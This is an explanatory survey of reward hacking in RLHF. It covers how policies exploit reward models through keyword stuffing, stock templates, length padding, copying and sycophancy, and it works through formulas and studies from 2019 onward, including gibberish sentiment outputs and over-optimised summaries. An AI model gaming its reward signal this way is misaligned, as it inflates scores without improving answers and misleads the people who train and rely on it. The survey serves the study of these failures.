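# Keyword stuffing, repetitive templates and length manipulation: how language models exploit reward models

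## How a reward model is trained and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The score is a proxy for quality, which nobody can measure directly at the scale of a training run. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without improving quality. In text, it often appears in surface features, which a reader can notice without judging an answer's content, such as favoured words, a fixed layout, repeated passages or unusual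 length.

Suppose a user asks, "My bread goes stale in two days. How do I keep it fresh?" A good answer might advise keeping the loaf in a bread box at room temperature, slicing and freezing whatever won't be eaten by the next day, and avoiding the refrigerator, where bread goes stale faster. A flawed scorer could rank each of the following answers above this one.

- "Adopt a scientifically proven, evidence-based freshness protocol with optimal moisture control and best-practice storage." This is keyword stuffing: inserting words or phrases that raise the score whether or not they serve the answer.
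- "Great question! Here are three key things to consider: 1. Storage. 2. Temperature. 3. Timing. I hope this helps!" The same frame would fit a question about tax. A repetitive template is a fixed opening, closing, layout or repeated passage that a policy uses across many prompts.
- The good answer, followed by a paragraph on the history of baking, the same advice in other words, and a summary of both. This is length manipulation: making responses longer because the score depends on length.

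Length manipulation can also mean writing less. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50 under a reward that checked only its final true-or-false label. Behaviour close to keyword stuffing also occurs outside RLHF. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model for recognising emotions was rewarded when its emotion words matched a reference answer. The metric disregarded synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and might produce a match, and the model filled its answers with emotion words. Both rewards were fixed rules. The flaws in a learned reward model are harder to see because they come from its training data.

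### From comparisons to a score

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2, and a label recording which response a labeller preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also far longer and included a courteous caveat. The label doesn't record which of these differences led to the preference.

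The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the good bread answer scores 2.0 and the templated one 1.0, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the good answer is 0.73. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 0.73, because the formula depends only on the difference. A difference of 3 gives 0.95.

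Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising −log P for the response they chose. In the bread example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the good answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the template, and the larger loss changes the scores more. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number.

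Preference labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the effect of independent deviations between labellers fades as comparisons accumulate if the deviations average to zero, but a systematic bias can persist, enter the reward model and change how likely the policy is to give particular responses. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect in working RLHF systems remains an open question.

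### Training against the score

The policy usually starts as a model already trained on written examples to follow instructions. Engineers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, for comparison. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The loop repeats over thousands of batches of prompts, or more.

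Two algorithms recur in the experiments on surface exploits. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, describes both. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an additional model to predict the reward from each point in a response. It makes a token (a word or piece of a word) more probable if the outcome was better than predicted, and less probable if it was worse. It also clips each update, so that a batch stops pushing a token's probability in the desired direction once it has moved by a set fraction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the predicting model with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a response becomes more probable if its reward is above the group's mean.

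Left to maximise the score alone, the policy can drift a long way from the model it started as. RLHF therefore commonly maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of that movement. For a single response the charge is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy has made it. A response that has become 20 times likelier has a logarithm of about 3.0, so at β = 0.1 it costs 0.3 points, and it still comes out ahead of a response with unchanged probability if it scores more than 0.3 points higher.

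The penalty depends only on how far the model moves, so it discourages a move towards better answers as much as an equally large move towards longer ones. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as developers have turned to reasoning tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that many training recipes for these tasks switch it off.

### How a weak correlation grows

Suppose that when two answers are equally good, labellers pick the one with 100 extra words 55% of the time. Someone checking the labels by hand could easily miss this preference. Liu and colleagues show that when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences in those features between the two responses. With these labels, the weight on length would be log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points per 100 words.

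This hardly matters within the data, because most pairs differ in length by only one or two hundred words, and a few tenths of a point seldom outweigh a real difference in quality. But the same weight gives an answer with 1,000 extra words a bonus of 2 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 88 per cent, rising to 98 per cent at 2,000 extra words. No labeller in this example saw such a pair, and most would probably have chosen the shorter answer.

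Optimisation pushes the policy towards exactly these cases. Making an answer truer or more useful is hard, and advice about bread can only get so good, whereas adding words is easy and the length term has no upper limit. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call traits like verbosity "survivor features" because they remain after many human criteria are compressed into one number. They argue that the policy drifts towards such traits because producing them is easier than improving the reasoning. That explanation is a hypothesis, but the arithmetic above depends on little more than words being easy to add.

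Real reward models are large neural networks that need not extrapolate linearly, and their scores far from the training data are close to arbitrary. Reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently once the inputs change, a problem that *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) discusses as underspecification. High accuracy on held-out comparisons offers little protection, because those comparisons come from the same mix of responses as the training data, and the trained policy produces a different mix.

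GRPO can further amplify a small bias. If the responses in a group are equally good and differ only in a feature that changes the reward by a hundredth of a point, the standard deviation of their rewards is also tiny, and dividing by it turns that difference into a full-sized training signal.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the early part of the drift. The paper is about models endorsing users' mistaken beliefs, but its theorem covers any bounded property of a response, including whether it contains a stock phrase. Under light optimisation, the property's average shifts by its covariance with the reward across the reference model's responses, divided by β. For a yes-or-no property, that covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward between responses with and without it, where p is the share of the reference model's responses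 that have the property. If a phrase appears in 10 per cent of responses, and those responses score half a point higher on average, its frequency would rise to about 14.5 per cent at β = 1. Stronger optimisation requires the exact formula for the optimal policy, which depends exponentially on the reward.

If the reference model never produces a phrase, p = 0 and the factor p(1 − p) is zero, so in theory training has nothing to amplify. Exploits should therefore tend to grow out of behaviours the model already shows, at least while training stays close to the theorem's idealised assumption of exact optimisation.

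### A biased scorer and an exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, from the true reward, what the designers want. The two are hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

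Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no cleaning plan can score higher than another on it while leaving fewer rooms clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. They also prove that once policies may choose at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A reward model fitted to a finite set of human comparisons seems unlikely to meet that standard.

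Under this strict definition, a reward function is hackable if a bad change of policy exists, however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues themselves call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". We therefore need to distinguish a biased scorer from an exploit.

A reward model is biased if it gives points for something other than quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length, formatting cues and agreement with the user among the features that reward models have wrongly tied to high scores. A researcher can demonstrate such a bias without training a policy, by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. A policy exploits the bias when it learns, from training against the reward model, to produce more of the feature and so raises its score without improving quality. This may not happen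 if β is high, if training stops early, or if the reference model never produces the feature. Longer responses alone don't show that a policy is exploiting a length bias, because it may be explaining more.

The sycophancy study measured the reward models' bias separately from the effect of optimising against them. For each question in which the user voiced a wrong belief, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. The bias appeared on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, where the agreeing responses had the higher mean score. To apply optimisation pressure, they sampled N responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement with the error became more frequent on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less frequent on the others.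 This selection changes no parameters, so it shows the direction of the pressure but not whether a policy learns to agree. The evidence for learning comes from a PPO-trained version of the model, which agreed with users' errors more often than the version without reinforcement learning.

### How to recognise an exploit

True quality can't be measured during training, so researchers rely on a gold score, a stronger or independent judgement that is not used in training and is the best available estimate of quality. It can come from human raters, a benchmark with known answers, or another model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and found that the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*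 (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only for the falling part, where true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases.

Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which, as Lambert explains, a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward is a flawed measure of quality. One easy check is to split the preference data in half, fit a reward model to each half, train the policy against one and track its score on the other. This catches quirks specific to one reward model, but it is much less effective at detecting a preference for long answers that is present throughout the labels, because both reward models will have learned it.

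The gap between proxy and gold scores can be large. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for format. Its reward grew 4.7-fold while its accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. This gap was easy to diagnose because the reward was a rule and the gold score was accuracy. In open-ended writing, the gold score is another fallible judgement, and if the judge also favours length, its scores will keep rising with the proxy.

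It also helps to measure features of the text, such as length. If the answers that labellers preferred averaged 220 words and the rejected ones 200, a policy that now writes 600 has gone well beyond anything the comparisons supported. Repetition can be measured too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares scores for repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, scored 11.51. Its score rose to 13.58 after training with RaR, a method that rewards the model directly on a self-verification signal, but fell to 7.52 with the paper's own method, so reinforcement learning does not always increase repetition. These measurements can detect a change in the writing, but the gold score is still needed to show that the change did not help.

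*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence. The policy was a language model that writes critiques of answers before judging them, and part of its reward, the process reward, depended on how closely its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, its responses became excessively long and the process reward rose, while the separate reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The model had learned to repeat the same critique. The researchers then changed the similarity scorer's prompt so that the scorer first checked for repeated arguments.

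## Copied and distorted summaries in the first experiments, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI ran several of the earliest experiments in training large language models on human preferences, and surface exploits appeared from the start. The main task in these experiments was summarisation. Labellers can compare short summaries quickly, but they have to read the source to judge them properly.

### Policies that copied, 2019

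In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four candidate summaries for each text. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices and used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy against it. Labelling continued during training, so the reward model kept learning from the policy's latest summaries.

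Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers, who compared the summaries with the sources and found that the policy was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A script that copied the first three sentences of each text did slightly better, beating the trained policy on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

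The policy copied selectively. On Reddit, 28.3% of its summaries began with the same three words as the post, but the figure was 0.2% for posts that opened with a filler word such as "hi" or "so". This is weak evidence that the reward model could identify useful sentences, because GPT-2 already avoided such openings before this training.

Copying also kept the summaries accurate. For each model, the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported. The copying model produced 26 accurate summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of news articles, whereas the original GPT-2 produced 6 of each. A version trained on human-written summaries produced 8 for Reddit and 19 for news. It paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

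Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 also sometimes copied before this training, and the copied sentences were accurate, so training made it copy more. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), likewise says that labellers preferred sentences copied wholesale when OpenAI had asked them only to ensure accuracy.

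Labellers also preferred the three-sentence script to human summaries, on 97% of posts and 89% of articles, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. The researchers suspected that labellers were taking a shortcut, because they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source and would finish sooner if they checked little else. The labels were certainly noisy. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. But some of the human summaries were also poor. One Reddit user had summed up a long post about a favourite singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeller could reasonably prefer three copied sentences to that.

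The policy copied far less when the researchers began reinforcement learning from the version trained on human summaries. It copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Labellers preferred the policy that copied more, choosing it in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news. The effect of the starting point fits the theoretical point that training amplifies what the reference model already does.

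Whether the copying was reward hacking depends on which gold score is used. The policy improved greatly on accuracy. It also improved on the labellers' own preference, which the reward model had predicted well. It failed only by the researchers' intended standard, that a summary should condense the text in new words, and the labels didn't reflect that standard. Copying has reappeared in later work, including an experiment in which it doubled even though an ensemble of reward models scored the outputs.

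The policy failed differently when the researchers removed the KL penalty. Its task was to continue passages from novels, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews rewarded it for sounding positive. In the published samples, it continues three unrelated passages, one of them about an exploded aircraft, with the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97% likely to be positive. The researchers then added a bonus for keeping the policy's choices spread out, but it still wrote gibberish, with "Love this ride instantly" recurring across the passages. These continuations combine keyword stuffing with a repetitive template.

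### Preference peaks and falls, 2020

Ziegler and colleagues blamed poor labels on the pace of continuous collection, which let bad work into the training data before anyone caught it. They proposed collecting labels in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed between batches. In 2020, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* presented a follow-up in which a team led by Stiennon took this approach. The new models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and learned from human-written Reddit summaries before reinforcement learning.

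The team also deliberately over-optimised some policies against a reward model, an earlier version of the one behind their main results. They varied the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further than others from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often, though the reward model still predicted improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, its predictions ran opposite to the labellers' choices.

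Labellers in 2019 liked the copying that the policy had learned, but in this case they disliked what it learned, so the reward model had predicted their preferences wrongly.

The paper's appendix includes summaries from a heavily optimised policy. Summaries of unrelated posts follow nearly the same template, including the misspellings. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, "citing" reasons, with the result "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a plea to change a "dumbass" policy. The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about because the policy filled in the template with the post's content, unlike the sentiment policy, which ignored its prompt.

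The trained policies wrote longer summaries than humans did. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so labellers might have preferred these summaries for their coverage or just for their length. The team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choice from which policy wrote the summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two summaries' lengths. Setting that ratio to 1 gives an estimate of how often a policy would win at equal length. This correction lowered the policies' win rate against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time.

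The same length correction helped the policies on news articles, which they had not trained on. Before the correction, their summaries were nearly as good as the human ones, and OpenAI reports that labellers rated the larger model's summaries higher at equal length. If labellers favour length, a policy that has learned to write short Reddit summaries is at a disadvantage against longer news summaries. The regression doesn't separate extra words that add information from those that don't, so it may remove some real quality along with the bias. Later studies tried to measure how much of the gain in reward came from length.

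### A simulated labeller, 2022

Plotting a curve like the one from 2020 in detail takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the human labellers with a gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training models to follow instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest as a test set. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage.

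They optimised with PPO and, like the sycophancy study, with best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's own, and there is an exact formula for the distance between the two distributions.

Take a response that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's responses to the same prompt. It wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so selection makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning responses gives

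KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and only about 10 at n = 60,000. Best-of-n therefore needs a huge number of samples to move far, whereas PPO moves the policy a little further with each update and can reach much larger divergences.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting model's average score to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

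Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first and b describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it, but their values differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

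Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the gold score peaks at b·d when d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

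With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples per prompt. The responses at this peak are 1 standard deviation better than the starting model's. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 samples and to 0.66 with 60,000. Someone watching only the proxy score would see it rise throughout and conclude that more samples were better.

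With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 1.01, almost the same as before, when d = 4.06. But the KL divergence there is 16.4, about four times as large. I chose these constants to match the pattern in the experiments, where reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

At a divergence of 64, the gain falls to 0.64, and at about 121 it reaches zero. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different methods, though it works well within a single method.

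Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, while the value of a stayed about the same for reinforcement learning. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the best achievable gain from 1.01 to 1.48. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers an explanation for the early part of the curve. If the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve, the best of n responses lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so even a perfect scorer gains only about 1.4d standard deviations, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. An imperfect scorer's gain is also limited by the number of comparisons it learned from, M, and this second limit grows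 with the square root of log M.

The paper tested that second ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57% for a straight line in M. The square root of log M grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range, so collecting more labels raises the peak slowly. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

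### Penalties and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. These runs don't support that claim, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

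Retraining the reward model on fresh labels looks more promising in theory. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and every stage follows the same curve. Each stage then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total gain exceeds that of a single run by b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this advantage from their formula but did not test it, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

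New labels can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts the labellers' preferences, as happened with the distorted summaries of 2020, but they don't stop a policy from exploiting a preference the labellers really hold. In 2019, the policy still produced copied summaries even though the reward model received new labels throughout training.

### What a falling gold score leaves open

Such a curve shows when optimisation starts to do harm, but not what the policy has learned. A policy that pads its answers and one that repeats a slogan could produce the same curve. Gao and colleagues discuss length bias only as a hypothetical case, but a footnote reports that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. The formulas contain no term for length or any other feature of the text.

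If the gold model itself favours long answers, padding will appear on the curve as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture differences between the labels and what people actually want. The copied summaries of 2019 were an example of such a difference.

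## Longer answers: what drove the reward in three RLHF settings

By 2023, most teams that used RLHF to make a model more helpful were reporting longer outputs, usually in passing. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023, revised 2024), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the reward a policy gains in training comes from length. Their study remains the most detailed measurement of length exploitation from that period.

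### Three kinds of preference data

The researchers worked with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, in versions that other teams had already fine-tuned on written examples. They trained reward models and policies separately on three datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to a general question.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of mostly technical question-and-answer sites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
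- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in a conversation. A language model wrote both replies, and its prompts determined which counted as better, for instance by asking for an unhelpful reply.

PPO increased the mean answer length in all three settings, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers sampled at most about 256 tokens per answer, and several of the published Stack answers break off mid-sentence, so the Stack figures probably understate the growth.

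One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards, its answer was longer and better. It correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and used a paragraph to rule out the other options, but it wrongly explained that a magnetic force between the two metals pulls them apart. Another question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The model first answered with one sentence about muscle memory. The later answer is mostly just longer. It lists several reasons, adds a remark about medical conditions, and concludes that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

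### Splitting the reward gain

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in a bucket have nearly the same length, so if their reward rises after PPO, something other than length must have changed. The researchers averaged these rises, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that length doesn't explain.

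Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each model.

| Length in tokens | Answers before | Mean reward before | Answers after | Mean reward after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The mean reward over all answers rises by 0.55, from 0.25 to 0.80. The buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 answers, so the non-length gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0) / 200 = 0.10, or 18% of the total. The other 0.45 arises because half the answers moved from the shortest bucket to the longest, where rewards were already higher. This weighting divides the gain exactly into these two parts when both models supply the same number of answers.

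In the real data, factors other than length accounted for 2.0% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The average reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82 points, but only about 0.02 of that remained when length was held fixed.

The WebGPT figure needs some caution because mean length more than doubled, so few buckets can have held many answers from both models, and a bucket with answers from only one can't be used to compare them. But the researchers also trained policies with a KL penalty three times as strong. On WebGPT, the resulting policy averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the starting model's average, and the non-length share was still only 15.1%. The share was 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. With this stronger penalty, an answer 40 tokens longer often gained more reward than PPO had added at a fixed length.

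The method can overstate or understate improvements if we read it as a measure of quality. A gain within a bucket may come from another surface feature, such as a numbered list. A gain from moving to a longer bucket may reflect useful detail that wouldn't fit in a shorter answer.

### Holding length back during training

Singhal and colleagues then tried to keep the reward while limiting the growth in length. They changed the PPO stage in four ways:

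- raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12;
- rescaling each batch of rewards by a running mean and standard deviation;
- omitting answers that exceeded a length limit, so that training didn't reinforce them;
- adding a penalty that grew with length.

The gold score comes from simulated judges, a panel of prompted OpenAI models that compared answers to 500 held-out prompts. The table gives each policy's mean answer length in tokens and its win rate against ordinary PPO. A win rate below 50% means the judges chose ordinary PPO's answers more often.

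| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers omitted | 127, 48% | failed to train | failed to train |
| Length penalty | failed to train | failed to train | 72, 44% |

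Every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than ordinary PPO. The researchers take this as a sign that length is hard to separate from reward. The lower reward is weak evidence on its own, because almost any restriction on an optimiser lowers the score it reaches. The failed runs on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward stopped rising once longer answers carried a penalty, are stronger evidence.

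The WebGPT column also contains a fairly clear case of reward hacking. With rescaled rewards, the policy averaged 128 tokens and a reward of −0.05, compared with 230 tokens and a reward of 0.25 for ordinary PPO. The judges were almost evenly split between the two, so about a hundred extra tokens raised the proxy reward by 0.30 without measurably improving the gold score. The starting model had a reward of −0.45 and clearly lost to ordinary PPO, which suggests that the early growth in length, or something that came with it, did help.

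In RLCD, by contrast, the stronger KL penalty produced slightly longer answers than ordinary PPO, but the judges still preferred ordinary PPO, so they weren't responding only to length. Later work has tested length penalties more thoroughly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that one such penalty made a policy overconfident.

### A reward that ignores the content

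If length explains most of the gain, a reward based only on length should reproduce much of the benefit of RLHF. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |len/L − 1|

Here len is the answer's length and L is the target length, both in tokens. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and one that is 50% shorter or longer scores 0.5. If L is 150, a 120-token answer scores 0.8 regardless of its content.

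The policy trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO, with a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences, won 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the two methods are indistinguishable.

It may seem odd that a formula blind to content can improve answers at all. The KL penalty explains how. The policy that best balances reward against KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to

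(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β)

Two responses of the same length earn the same reward here, so the second factor multiplies both equally, and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change during training. In theory, then, the length-only policy is the starting model with a different mix of lengths. It writes the same kind of 150-token answer as the starting model, but more often. PPO only approximates this, but the win rates suggest that the starting model's longer answers were already better, in the judges' view, than its shorter ones.

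Removing the KL penalty made the length-only policy worse, and the same formula explains why. With β at zero, every response of L tokens gets the same reward, even one word repeated 150 times, so accidental changes during training can damage the text without lowering the reward. A learned reward model usually gives at least some weight to content, but in this experiment only the KL penalty tied the answers to their questions.

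### Whether the judges also favour length

The simulated judges may have favoured long answers themselves. They came from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used prompted language models as a cheap substitute for human labellers. *AlpacaFarm* found that people preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time, and the simulated judges 64% of the time. The panel of judges agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another human did (65% against 66%), so it was a reasonable stand-in for them.

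A preference for longer answers can change how models rank. In one AlpacaFarm comparison, people rated a PPO-trained 7-billion-parameter model slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53% against a common opponent. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to write fewer than 1,000 characters, and they thought this was the likely reason. On a similar benchmark without this limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the smaller model won 44%.

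Other studies have found the same preference for longer answers in automatic judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected a judge's preferences for length, much as OpenAI had corrected its labellers' choices in 2020. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges on medical questions, doubling an answer's length was still associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking on one dataset.

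So part of the improvement over the starting model, for both ordinary PPO and the length-only reward, may be an artefact of the judging. The comparison between the two is harder to dismiss, because the same judges assessed both. If the policy had learned much about content from the learned reward model, the judges should have preferred ordinary PPO to the length-only version, unless they were too insensitive to content to detect the difference. They evidently responded to content to some degree, since on RLCD they preferred ordinary PPO to a policy with slightly longer answers.

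### How a reward model learns to count words

The length bias was already present in the reward models. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. The correlations averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Squaring these averages suggests that length could account for roughly half of the variation in reward on WebGPT, 30% on Stack and 45% on RLCD.

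The preference for longer answers was much weaker in the training data. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. WebGPT's data had the weakest preference for length, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length.

The correlation between reward and length depends on how much the reward varies with length compared with everything else. Even a small bonus for length will dominate a reward model's scores if the model has learned little about the content. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 62% of held-out preferences, about six points more than always picking the longer answer. The models for Stack and RLCD reached 70% and 80%, so they had evidently learned more besides length.

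To see what the reward models were learning from, the researchers trained them for five passes over the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded how much higher each model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one. They averaged these margins for each pair and used the result as a measure of the model's confidence. The average was close to zero for most pairs, so the models hardly learned to tell those answers apart. In pairs with a large positive average, the labeller had almost always preferred the longer answer. The average was large and negative when a model scored the rejected answer much higher, and in those pairs the rejected answer was usually the longer one.

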